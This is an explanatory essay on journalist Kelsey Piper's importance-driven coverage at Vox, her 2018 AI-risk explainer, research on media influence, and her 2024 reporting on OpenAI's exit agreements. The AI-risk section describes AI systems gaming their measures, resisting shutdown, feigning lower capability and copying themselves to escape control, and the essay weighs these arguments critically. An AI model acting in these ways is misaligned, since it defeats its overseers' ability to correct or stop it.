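# Kelsey Piper's case for journalism about what matters most, including AI risk

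## Choosing stories by importance at Vox's Future Perfect

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist who came to the field from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where time and money do the most good. She founded the student effective altruism group at Stanford University and later led the writing team at Triplebyte, a recruiting firm for software engineers, according to the EA Forum's profile *Kelsey Piper*. She also kept a Tumblr blog, The Unit of Caring, for about five years. In September 2018 Vox, an American news site focused on explaining policy, hired her for Future Perfect, a section it was about to launch to cover important problems through ideas drawn from effective altruism. Semafor's *The left gets a new publication* reported that she joined The Argument, a new liberal publication, in August 2025 as one of its first staff writers. She covers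 AI, tech, science and politics there, according to The Argument's *The Team*.

Piper made the case for this kind of journalism as early as February 2019, in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a long interview published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice based on effective altruism. She argued that journalists should explain the world's most important problems even when those problems aren't in the news. She considered AI risk one of these problems, meaning the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. She thought newspapers should cover policy on such risks as a regular subject because it matters.

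Effective altruists usually compare problems by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little attention or money a problem gets relative to its importance) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Most newsrooms don't choose stories this way. The first clear article on a problem nobody covers may add a lot to what readers know, while the thousandth article on a presidential tweet adds almost nothing, however many of them click on it.

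Dylan Matthews, who led Future Perfect, and Ezra Klein, who co-founded Vox, had been thinking for years about how to choose stories by importance. Earlier, when they covered Senate procedure together at The Washington Post, Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important. Klein would answer that if they covered what was, "we'd never write about anything but malaria." Piper told this story in *Future Perfect*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in October 2019, and added that she didn't think Klein was quite right.

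### How the news cycle crowds out important subjects

Piper's explanation is about incentives and doesn't assume that anyone had bad motives. A site funded by advertising needs many page views, and many departments at Vox had targets for them. An opinion piece on the day's politics takes a few hours to write and tends to get a lot of views, while an article on the evidence about a slow-moving problem takes longer and tends to get fewer.

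Vox's software showed Piper how many people had an article open at that moment, how far down they had read, where they had come from and which links they clicked. She found it hard to stop looking and thought she'd do better to check once a week. Even without a traffic target, a writer who wants readers quickly learns which subjects attract them.

Piper's most-read article at the time was "Billionaires Don't Run for President", which came out the day Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks, announced he was considering a run. In it she argued that a billionaire with political goals has better ways to pursue them, since candidates who pay for their own campaigns have a mixed record. Piper stood by the article but attributed its success to the headline and the timing. She contrasted it with a review of the research on skills programmes in poor countries, the sort of article that never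 gets such a response.

The trouble with the second kind of article comes partly from the research itself. A typical good study in development economics finds a promising effect, roughly in line with the one or two earlier studies, and calls for more work. Knowledge accumulates this way, but it makes a dull headline. Writers can get excellent headlines from studies that overturn everything, but in Piper's experience those studies are pretty often wrong. So a writer who chases attention ends up with stories that are both less important and less accurate.

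Readers then share mostly the articles that provoke them. Piper thought this explained why journalism looked so consumed by the fight over Donald Trump. She didn't believe most reporters were trying to convert anyone. Journalists wrote about other subjects too, but readers didn't share those articles, so their friends never saw them.

Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested that the audience was therefore to blame. Piper partly agreed. She gave the example of local news, saying that people want someone to expose corruption at city hall but don't want to read the local paper, so it closes.

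Piper had been in the job for about four months when she gave this account, and she said she hadn't been in the industry long enough to be very confident about it. She had numbers from only one section. Still, each step is plausible, and if the account is right, removing the page-view target should change the choice of stories.

### What the grant paid for

Future Perfect was a test of that. It launched on 15 October 2018 with $380,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). (Piper usually described it as a one-year grant.) The money paid for new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and it let Matthews leave the politics beat. Matthews was in effect describing the neglectedness criterion when he told Nieman Lab that some topics with a real effect on human beings "didn't get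 as much coverage" in the traditional sections of a news site.

Piper says that the foundation gave very little editorial direction and that neither it nor Vox set a page-view requirement. The section's stated mission also helped, because its writers could point to it when they passed up the story everyone else was covering.

Piper still worked fast. On most mornings she sent her editor about three story ideas. One or two were topical, and one or two were big questions she wanted Vox to answer. She found ideas in new research, in news about large philanthropists, and in effective altruist forums, especially where people seemed confused about something. The editor picked the one or two he liked best. Piper then called researchers, wrote the article and tried to file it before going home, often while revising the previous day's. The goal was one article every working day, but she published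 about four a week because some took longer and a fair number fell through when the facts turned out to be less clear than the pitch had suggested.

Articles about big questions often opened with a news hook, a current event that led into a longer-lasting subject. Piper regarded this as the best outcome, because such an article gets the traffic of news and stays useful afterwards. She recommended something similar to reporters who lacked her freedom to choose stories. If they had to write about the latest Trump tweet, they could use it to explain something complicated.

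She wouldn't use just any hook, though. Someone had pitched her a story about dogs that can smell malaria in children, with charming photographs. She turned it down because she doubted that dogs would ever play a big part in fighting malaria. Then she wondered aloud whether that was a mistake, since the dogs might have drawn readers who would have stayed to read about bed nets. An article on an important subject doesn't do much good if nobody reads it.

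The grant reduced the influence of page views but did not eliminate it. Piper admitted that when she had to choose between a development study and a "big idea" story, her knowledge of the readership pushed her toward the big idea.

### Who read it

Piper gave Wiblin and Harris rough readership figures for early 2019. A middling article got 15,000 to 20,000 readers, and one that reached 100,000 was a clear success. Some write-ups of global development studies got only about 2,000, which made her and her mother sad. Stories about animals, existential risks and big, unusual ideas did better than stories about poverty.

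By October the upper end of her readership range was much higher, with an article on the backlash against plant-based meat reaching 2.5 million people in a few days. Piper also said that readers were surprisingly interested in articles about scientific studies that fail to hold up, and that AI "does pretty well".

Asked what would have happened without grants, Piper said that Vox planned to keep the writers anyway but would probably have steered them toward subjects that draw readers, such as AI and plant-based meat. So by late 2019, global poverty coverage needed protection from the pressure for page views, while AI coverage could more or less support itself. If most newspapers had not covered AI risk until then, a shortage of writers who understood the subject and editors willing to let them cover it explains this better than a shortage of interested readers. Piper said that even the best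 reporter struggles on an unfamiliar beat and gets sidelined by editors who don't see the point of it.

She also estimated in her head that a grant like Rockefeller's buys hundreds of views per dollar, which looks too high. Three writers who each publish four articles a week for 14 months produce about 730 articles. At 20,000 readers per article, that makes some 15 million views, or around 40 per dollar. Hits raise the average, but reaching 200 views per dollar would take about 25 more as popular as the plant-based meat article.

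### The one measured effect

At the October 2019 conference, Piper offered one number that came closer than views to measuring how much good the journalism did. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those it finds most cost-effective, asks donors why they gave. Donors who cited Vox had given about $250,000 in 2018.

Piper thought the figure was probably a substantial underestimate of the donations Vox's coverage had prompted, because it leaves out people who donated directly to the recommended charities and people who skipped the question. Future Perfect existed for only the last eleven weeks of 2018. Those weeks included November and December, when most giving happens, but she gave some of the credit to what Vox had written about effective giving before the launch. She expected the 2019 figures to be more decisive.

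Another problem, which she didn't raise, is that a donor who names Vox might have found GiveWell another way, or given the same money to a different good charity. The $250,000 counts donations that people associated with Vox, and the amount that wouldn't have been given without Vox could be much smaller.

Even so, the number gives some support to Future Perfect's coverage of poverty, the subject its readers clicked on least, because GiveWell's top charities work mostly on malaria and other diseases of poverty. A few thousand people who read to the end and then give money may be worth more than a couple of million who don't, and a page-view target would have led Vox to drop those articles. The figure can't support the coverage of AI risk, because there is no donation form where those readers could say why they gave. For that coverage, Piper had only a guess about how public attitudes might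 help the people working on the problem, and she called the benefits very hard to quantify.

### The worry about partisanship

Some effective altruists feared that Future Perfect would harm the causes it covered. Vox leans left, and if it was the only large outlet to regularly cover factory farming or AI risk, readers might see those causes as liberal and conservatives might come to oppose them.

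Piper had mixed feelings about this. She doubted that The Wall Street Journal would write about factory farming even if someone offered it a grant, though she would have been thrilled to see it. She thought people who care about a cause should pitch it to audiences who aren't hearing about it, in terms those audiences find compelling, and that other outlets should start covering the same problems. She was nervous about the suggestion that effective altruists should talk less about politics to look neutral. When Wiblin pointed out that British conservatives had pushed animal welfare reforms as much as the left had, she conceded that it would be unfortunate if Vox was making a universal issue look like a liberal one.

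Piper and Wiblin were less worried about partisanship on catastrophic risks, since nobody is in favour of nuclear war. Keiran Harris, the show's producer, disagreed in the episode's closing discussion. He accepted that no Republican wants a nuclear war, but said the parties were still split over what to do about the danger. He cited a 2013 YouGov poll in which 55% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported unilaterally cutting American nuclear weapons. Whether a smaller arsenal makes the country safer is largely a question of fact, but people's answers followed party lines. Climate change had become so partisan that someone's view of it predicts their view of abortion, and Harris feared the same would be true of AI safety in a few decades. He also thought Wiblin had been too generous to Vox in placing it on the centre left, because he considered it further left than The Washington Post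 or The Atlantic.

Michelle Hutchinson, a colleague of theirs, was less gloomy. She thought that if issues become tied to parties more or less by accident, a deliberate effort might separate them. Wiblin added that a cause that picks a side can gain real influence over it, so neutrality also has a drawback.

Harris has the stronger argument, because a shared dislike of catastrophe is very little evidence that people will agree on how to prevent it. Piper's remedy is also harder to carry out than it sounds. In the same interview, she said she would have reservations about copies of Future Perfect at other outlets unless they hired people with a background in effective altruism, and she wasn't sure an AI desk would do any good without such people. Few conservative papers are likely to staff a desk that way. Her own career hasn't widened the political range much either, since The Argument describes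 its purpose as making a "combative case for liberalism". Even so, The Nation (2025), a left-wing magazine, dismissed her work for Future Perfect as "tech-boosting columns".

A related question is whether this is journalism or campaigning. 80,000 Hours first released the interview as *Kelsey Piper on the room for important advocacy within journalism* (2019). The current title drops "advocacy" and refers instead to journalists having room "to write about important things". Piper's position was somewhere between the two. She took the job for effective altruist reasons and thought it was one of the best ways she could improve the world. But she insisted that Future Perfect was not an effective altruist outlet, and that it would report in detail on GiveWell if the organization turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts.

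### Funders and staff since 2019

Rockefeller didn't renew its grant. According to Piper, the foundation wasn't especially unhappy, but the project was far from what it normally funds. Other donors then funded the project. EA Forum's *Future Perfect*, citing Vox's support page, lists James McClave for 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators for 2020 to 2021, and the BEMC Foundation for 2021 to 2023. Animal Charity Evaluators does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for global health, and Piper had used its staff as a source for an article on which kinds of animal campaign work. By August 2022 the team had grown to nine.

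That same month, Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded the section $200,000 for a reporting project planned for 2023. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud. In December, Matthews disclosed the grant in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), an article on the movement's failings, and wrote that the project was on pause. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got* reported that Vox said it intended to give the remaining money to a restitution fund if one was set up. Other newsrooms had the same problem, including the nonprofit ProPublica, which decided to give its money back and lost two further payments, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022).

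The disclosure didn't satisfy everyone. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* quoted it and called the article containing it an arrogant defence of effective altruism. That seems harsh on Matthews, who had written that the movement needed much stronger guardrails. But Future Perfect had devoted a podcast season to how donors shape the movements they fund, so its staff almost certainly knew the danger.

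Piper and Matthews, the section's two writers when Piper gave her interview, have since left. Piper moved to The Argument, which started with $4 million of venture capital, according to The Nation. Matthews left two months later, in October 2025, and *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* (Roush, 2025) reported that he was going to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism. Vox has kept its mixed funding model, and in July 2026 its ethics page listed philanthropic grants, advertising and membership as sources of revenue (Vox, 2026).

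## The 2018 explainer on AI risk and what it could change

On 21 December 2018, about two months after Future Perfect launched, Vox published Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. It is an explainer, an article that answers basic questions about a subject instead of reporting a new event. Piper answered nine questions, from what AI is to how worried we should be.

Piper had several weeks to write the explainer, while most of her articles took a day or two, and she and her editor spent several more weeks revising it. It ran to more than 5,000 words. She told Wiblin and Harris that she could have had 8,000 but didn't think the extra length would help anyone understand the subject better.

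Piper's editor started by writing down about ten questions he had about AI risk, such as whether we could just turn the AI off, whether AI can really get that smart, and what it would even do. Piper said the list made the article much easier to write, because these were reasonable questions that reasonable people would have. The list also suited the advice Vox gave its writers in training, to assume that readers are smart but know nothing about the topic.

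She also anticipated the objection that AI risk is a fantasy of Silicon Valley people who believe they'll either save the world or destroy it. To answer it, she quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected machines to take control at some stage, and his wartime colleague I.J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines. She also quoted university researchers, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Nick Bostrom at Oxford. In the interview she added that, according to polls, people in Silicon Valley worry less about AI than the general public does. Wiblin noticed that some sceptics dismiss the worry whoever holds it, calling experts biased and the public uninformed.

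### From a cheating game player to a catastrophe

Piper's argument starts from how people build modern AI. Programmers used to write detailed rules for each task. Now they mostly choose how to measure a system's success and let it learn. The system learns to do well on that measure, which is rarely exactly what they want.

Piper took examples from a list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. One group of researchers wanted simulated creatures to jump, so they measured how high the creatures' feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. A program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* found a bug that made a key reappear and used the bug to raise its score.

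A program that cheats at Atari hurts nobody, but a program that predicts which convicts will reoffend learns from the records of a biased justice system, so its predictions will probably be biased too. Piper argued that the harm is limited only because the systems are limited, and that the failures will get bigger if people build much more powerful systems with the same methods.

To explain how they could become catastrophic, she turned to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A chess program takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. More computing power would also help it win, and so would stopping someone from switching it off mid-game. Nobody has to program these aims in, because they're useful for almost any goal. In Piper's most extreme example, a system whose goal is to estimate some number with high confidence kills everyone so it can use all the world's computers for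 the calculation.

She gives the same answer to the question about turning an AI system off. A smart system could predict that nervous people would shut it down, so it would try not to alarm them, perhaps by pretending to be dumber than it was. If it had internet access, it could send copies of itself elsewhere.

The first half of this argument is strong, since the failures are real and anyone can look them up. The step to resisting shutdown is weaker. A program that exploits a bug shows that its designers chose a bad measure, but not that it would try to stay switched on. Piper wrote that AI systems already preserve themselves and accumulate resources, in the form of weird glitches in games, but her examples only show systems scoring points in ways nobody intended. Her claims about self-preservation and resources depend on Omohundro's reasoning, which applies to systems that can make plans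 about the world outside the game, and the game-playing systems of 2018 couldn't do that.

### Leaving out the sudden leap

The case for worrying about AI has often relied on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, for instance by repeatedly improving its own design. Piper thought this was quite likely, and the explainer describes how it could happen. But she didn't want the argument to depend on it. Many people find the idea complicated or sketchy, and if it's central to the case, anyone who rejects it will conclude there is nothing to worry about. Her argument about growing failures works whether progress is fast or slow.

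The explainer seems to have persuaded at least one sceptic. Matthews had publicly doubted that AI posed much of a threat, but later tweeted that he had changed his mind. Piper said he found this version of the argument compelling and hadn't seen it before. She also thought he had never been as far from her view as his public scepticism implied, since he already believed that many problems deserve some resources.

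Starting from present-day failures also let Piper treat the debates about biased and opaque algorithms as part of the same problem, when others saw them as a distraction from it or a rival to it. But she thought it would be misleading to support AI safety with people's fear that self-driving cars would run over their grandmothers, because that isn't the same sort of problem.

She was less careful in two other places. The original opening said that many AI researchers believe carelessly deployed AI could "end all life on earth", which is more than her argument supports. A later version says instead that it could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future. She also wrote that most experts in the AI field think AI is likelier than climate change to cause human extinction. Her reason was that analysts of existential risk don't expect climate change to kill everyone, but those analysts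 are a much smaller group than AI experts and do a different job. She concluded more mildly that, whether or not humanity should be afraid, "we should definitely be doing our homework."

### What Piper expected it to do

Wiblin asked how educating the public about AI risk would reduce that risk. Voters might become more worried, but it isn't obvious what would happen next.

Piper's answer was about careers. Suppose a smart person, whether a student or already established, reads the argument and decides to work on AI safety. Their friends and family might say they've heard about it and are glad someone is working on it, as they would if the person had chosen to make organ donation safer. Or they might think of it as "that weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". Piper thought the difference between these reactions matters to a lot of people, and that the typical Vox reader, who is well-meaning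 but not very informed about AI, could help make the first more likely.

She wasn't sure that coverage did much good beyond that point. She didn't know whether readers would gain a lot from articles on slow and fast takeoffs, or on how OpenAI's approach differed from that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI safety. (She had given money to MIRI and disclosed this in the explainer.) She wanted to write those articles anyway and was looking for news hooks.

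I find this account believable partly because it asks so little. 

According to the explainer, around 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety. If five people who would otherwise have been put off joined them, the field would grow by a tenth. Five people would be far too few to show up in any survey of Vox's readers.

Readers told Piper that *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* gave them a clear explanation they could point others to. In November 2020, the EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings on effective altruism, included the article in its chapter on AI risk.

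### How an explainer could do harm

The Centre for Effective Altruism had been sceptical of mass media since before Future Perfect existed. Vaughan (2017) set out its reasons in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. Fidelity is how much of an idea's original content survives when people pass it on. It depends on how many ideas a format can cover, how deeply it can cover them, whether the audience can respond, and whether people tend to change their minds in that setting. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long personal conversation does well.

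Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Its supporters had written a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis on it, which carefully discussed questions such as who would take the job otherwise. Newspapers turned this into headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan feared that such coverage makes more people aware of an idea without making them like it, which could reduce the number who ever adopt it.

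Piper mostly agreed. She said that very few complicated ideas will stick with someone after one 2,000-word article, and that nobody should base a case for impact on readers changing their minds that way. An article can get people interested enough to click through to the experts, and a series of articles can do a bit more.

Piper could have defended the explainer more strongly. It covers many ideas in some depth, though readers can't ask questions. By 2018 the public already had a low-fidelity version of AI risk, made up largely of alarming quotations from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Piper opened with those quotations and then explained the reasoning behind them in 5,000 words. Most Vox readers were never going to read a philosophy paper, so without the explainer they would have had only the quotations.

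Wiblin raised a different danger, that articles persuading people AI will be enormously powerful could make companies and governments hurry to build it first. He thought Vox was a very small part of that discussion. Piper said she kept the problem in mind and tried to make AI sound "as un-sexy as possible". She stressed that a system nobody can control won't benefit anyone, including its creators. She also avoided stories about AI ending death or colonizing the galaxy, which she wasn't comfortable writing anyway.

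The explainer doesn't entirely stick to this. It says that success with AI could bring decades or centuries of innovation all at once, and it quotes DeepMind on the benefits for climate and healthcare. An ambitious government could read those lines as a reason to hurry. But DeepMind and OpenAI already knew that AI might be valuable, so Wiblin's "drop in the ocean" seems about right.

Readers might also learn the wrong lesson from the examples of biased sentencing software and careless companies. They could decide that the companies need regulating and stop there, without noticing that nobody knows how to make a very powerful system safe, so regulators wouldn't know what precautions to require. Piper did write that even if we knew the right precautions, "and right now we don't", we would still have to get every developer to take them, and she called giving AI our values a very hard engineering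 problem. But these points come late in a long article, and the examples of bias come near the start. The mistake wouldn't matter much for the reaction of friends and family, but it would matter a lot for voters choosing between policies.

### What experiments on news coverage have found

Researchers can rarely run experiments on the effects of journalism, because editors don't let them decide what to publish. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White spent nearly five years persuading news outlets to take part in an experiment, and recruited 48, most of them small. In each of 35 trials, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or abortion. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news and randomly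 chose which one the articles would run in. They then compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week there were 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's posts or about 10% of a normal week's. The rise came partly from more people posting. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

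This is good evidence for Piper's general view of journalism. The articles had to be ready to run in either week, which ruled out breaking news, so a few small outlets got thousands of people talking about subjects that weren't in the headlines. But the effect had disappeared by about the sixth day, and Piper's case depends on an effect that lasts for years. The articles also covered policy areas that Americans already argued about, which didn't include AI.

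A later experiment suggests that Piper's hope is more realistic for what readers know than for how they feel or which policies they support. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. Across four trials, about 15,000 readers saw a copy of the homepage with a short item that was either true or false, and the researchers corrected the false items afterwards. Of those who read, correctly, that crime had fallen, 68.5% then answered that it had, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it had risen. The items had almost no effect on how safe people felt or whether they supported facial recognition in public places. The trials on unemployment, energy and the gender pay gap had similar results.

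Piper wanted friends and family to respond, "I heard about that" and "That's important." An article can apparently give people the knowledge for the first response. The German results are discouraging about whether it can also change their attitude about what is important, but those results come from a few sentences on a homepage, and a 5,000-word argument might do better.

Experiments about AI itself are more encouraging. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This supports Piper's decision to treat the two as parts of one problem.

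The largest shifts come from a much weaker study. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

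The study had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker was a co-author. People who have just listened to someone for an hour may also want to agree with him. Even taken at face value, the result isn't entirely good news for explainers. All the groups arrived with similar estimates, but afterwards the people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher ones, and newcomers' confidence rose the most, roughly as someone worried about fidelity would predict.

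None of these studies followed participants long enough to see whether they changed careers, or asked how their families reacted. A proper test of Piper's claim would have to do both, and it would need a very large number of readers because few of them would be likely to work on AI safety.

### After AI became a leading news subject

Some of the explainer is out of date. Piper wrote in 2018 that nobody knew how to design an AI that reads a book and retains an understanding of the concepts. AI systems now do this routinely, and Kestin and Soares could mention some capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad. A writer today needs much less space to persuade readers that AI could get that smart.

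The idea that AI might be dangerous is no longer obscure either. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll of American voters that July, 70% agreed with it, according to Kestin and Soares. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. The lower figure among students is a difficulty for Piper's account, because the friends of a smart student considering AI safety are mostly other students. But the statement goes further than she did, and a student can reject it and still think that some people should be working on the problem.

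People who agree with a statement in a poll won't necessarily act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect the danger with their own lives. It recommends talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health and relationships, based on a test of messages with 1,063 respondents. Piper also began with nearer harms, but she used them to explain why more powerful systems would be dangerous. A campaign that stops at the nearer harms may win more support for regulation while leaving the public no better informed about the technical problem.

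Piper's doubt about more detailed coverage also seems less warranted now. Clear introductions to AI risk were rare in 2018, but there are plenty today. Readers who already accept that AI could be dangerous can learn more from an article about what a particular company is doing to address the risk than from another introduction.

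## The 2024 reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Piper published two articles about exit agreements at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They are the clearest example of her journalism leading to change.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same week it launched a talking version of ChatGPT. They had led the team working on the dangers of AI systems far smarter than people. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but a few days later he explained that he was worried about the company's attitude to safety. Other former employees kept quiet, and outsiders speculated about why.

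In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on 17 May, Piper (2024) reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It included a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life, and it forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

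### What departing staff stood to lose

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, and it often makes up most of a startup employee's pay. Employees earn it gradually, which is called vesting. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, a podcast interview about the articles, McKenzie described a common schedule in which a new employee gets no equity for the first year, a quarter of it when that year ends, and the rest monthly over the next three years. People in the industry think of vested equity as almost the same as salary already in their bank account.

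Shares in a private company like OpenAI can be hard to sell. OpenAI occasionally held tender offers, in which it found buyers and let current and former employees sell to them. One such deal valued the company at $86 billion in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

Companies often pay people to keep quiet, for example by offering severance to laid-off workers. Piper disapproves of this, because she thinks society benefits when former employees can criticise a company. But a well-paid AI researcher can turn down severance and find another job. OpenAI, however, was offering people something they thought they already owned, and Piper doubted that the story would have drawn so much attention without that detail. Some had signed about seven years earlier, when OpenAI was a tiny nonprofit, and had promised never to criticise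 what it later became.

In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, had already severely restricted such promises in severance agreements, though its decision didn't cover supervisors, as IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) pointed out.

### How Piper got the story

Piper had covered OpenAI since 2018 and interviewed Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, in 2019. OpenAI said it was building AI generally smarter than humans, for the benefit of all humanity, and that it wanted the world's input. Many journalists she spoke to took this as the usual hype, like cryptocurrency companies' claims that they'll replace the financial system. Piper believed OpenAI meant it, and told McKenzie that this made her scrutinise the company more closely than the rest of the industry.

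Piper had heard years earlier that OpenAI made people sign a restrictive agreement when they left. She learned of the threat to their equity only when she started investigating, and it shocked her. By then a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had said publicly that he gave up his equity so he could leave without signing. In *OpenAI Fallout*, a long commentary on the affair, Mowshowitz (2024) gives him much of the credit, because everyone before him had signed and so couldn't talk about it.

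Other former employees helped by insisting on email when OpenAI suggested discussing the agreement over the phone. This left a written record of what the company had told them, which Piper later reviewed.

Her second article, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, conversations with former employees and the views of four employment law experts. Vox reproduced the most important documents so readers could check them. In two cases, OpenAI had given people seven days to sign long, complicated documents. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect their equity and added that "we're just doing things by the book."

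Another former employee refused to sign and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them, and OpenAI could truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity.

Piper also looked at who had signed the papers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and another executive signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the secret agreement. The incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity gave OpenAI broad powers to take it back. The three signatures on those documents, dated April 2023, were all by Sam Altman, the chief executive.

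### What OpenAI admitted and withdrew

OpenAI conceded a little more with each statement. It hadn't answered Piper before the first article came out. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't if people refused to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

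The next day, 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote that he hadn't known about it but should have. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May, the day of the second article, OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from their non-disparagement promises, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. OpenAI sent former employees a message on 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), which said Vox's report had set off the concerns among staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year before, wrote on 24 May that he had signed his agreement only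 to keep his equity. The old terms had barred him from disclosing that he had signed.

Altman's claim that he didn't know is hard to believe but hard to disprove, because chief executives sign long documents they haven't read. But Mowshowitz argues that lawyers don't add such an unusual clause to a company's papers without telling anyone, and points out that Lightcap signed exit papers with similar language as late as 29 April 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov, in a court declaration in April 2025, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in support of a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

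The release also had gaps. OpenAI said in an email that it didn't intend to enforce the promises, but Mowshowitz doubted that the email was legally binding, and it didn't mention tender offers. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell "regardless of where they work", which leaves open whether they could be prevented from selling because of what they say.

A lawyer who writes such contracts partly defended the practice, telling Mowshowitz that people who get equity should expect to promise not to disparage the company, and that anyone who signs without legal advice has themselves to blame. But the lawyer thought the seven-day deadline was seriously wrong.

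### What followed, and how much of it came from the articles

Some of the later pressure on OpenAI came directly from Piper's work. On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators (2024) cited her second article when they asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI wouldn't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked about OpenAI barring people from tender offers. On 8 August, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) quoted her first article in their own letter to him.

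In its 31 July reply to the five senators, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce the agreements except in specific cases, according to NDTV. Soon afterwards, a spokesperson said OpenAI had voided them in May "for all current and former employees", The Washington Post reported in *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI's announcement in May was narrower because it excluded mutual agreements.

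Piper's reporting is less clearly linked to the open letter that current and former employees published on 4 June. *A Right to Warn about Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to let staff warn the public and regulators about risks. Warren and Trahan say that the letter came after the revelations, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* mentions Vox's report as background, but neither says that Piper's articles prompted the letter. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had refused to sign his exit agreement before Piper wrote about it, so he may well have spoken out anyway.

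Also in June, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law. They alleged, among other things, that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to a press release from their lawyers, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The release doesn't mention Vox, but the lawyers' letter to the SEC refers to reforms OpenAI was making "in light of public disclosures", which surely include Piper's. The SEC responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post couldn't establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

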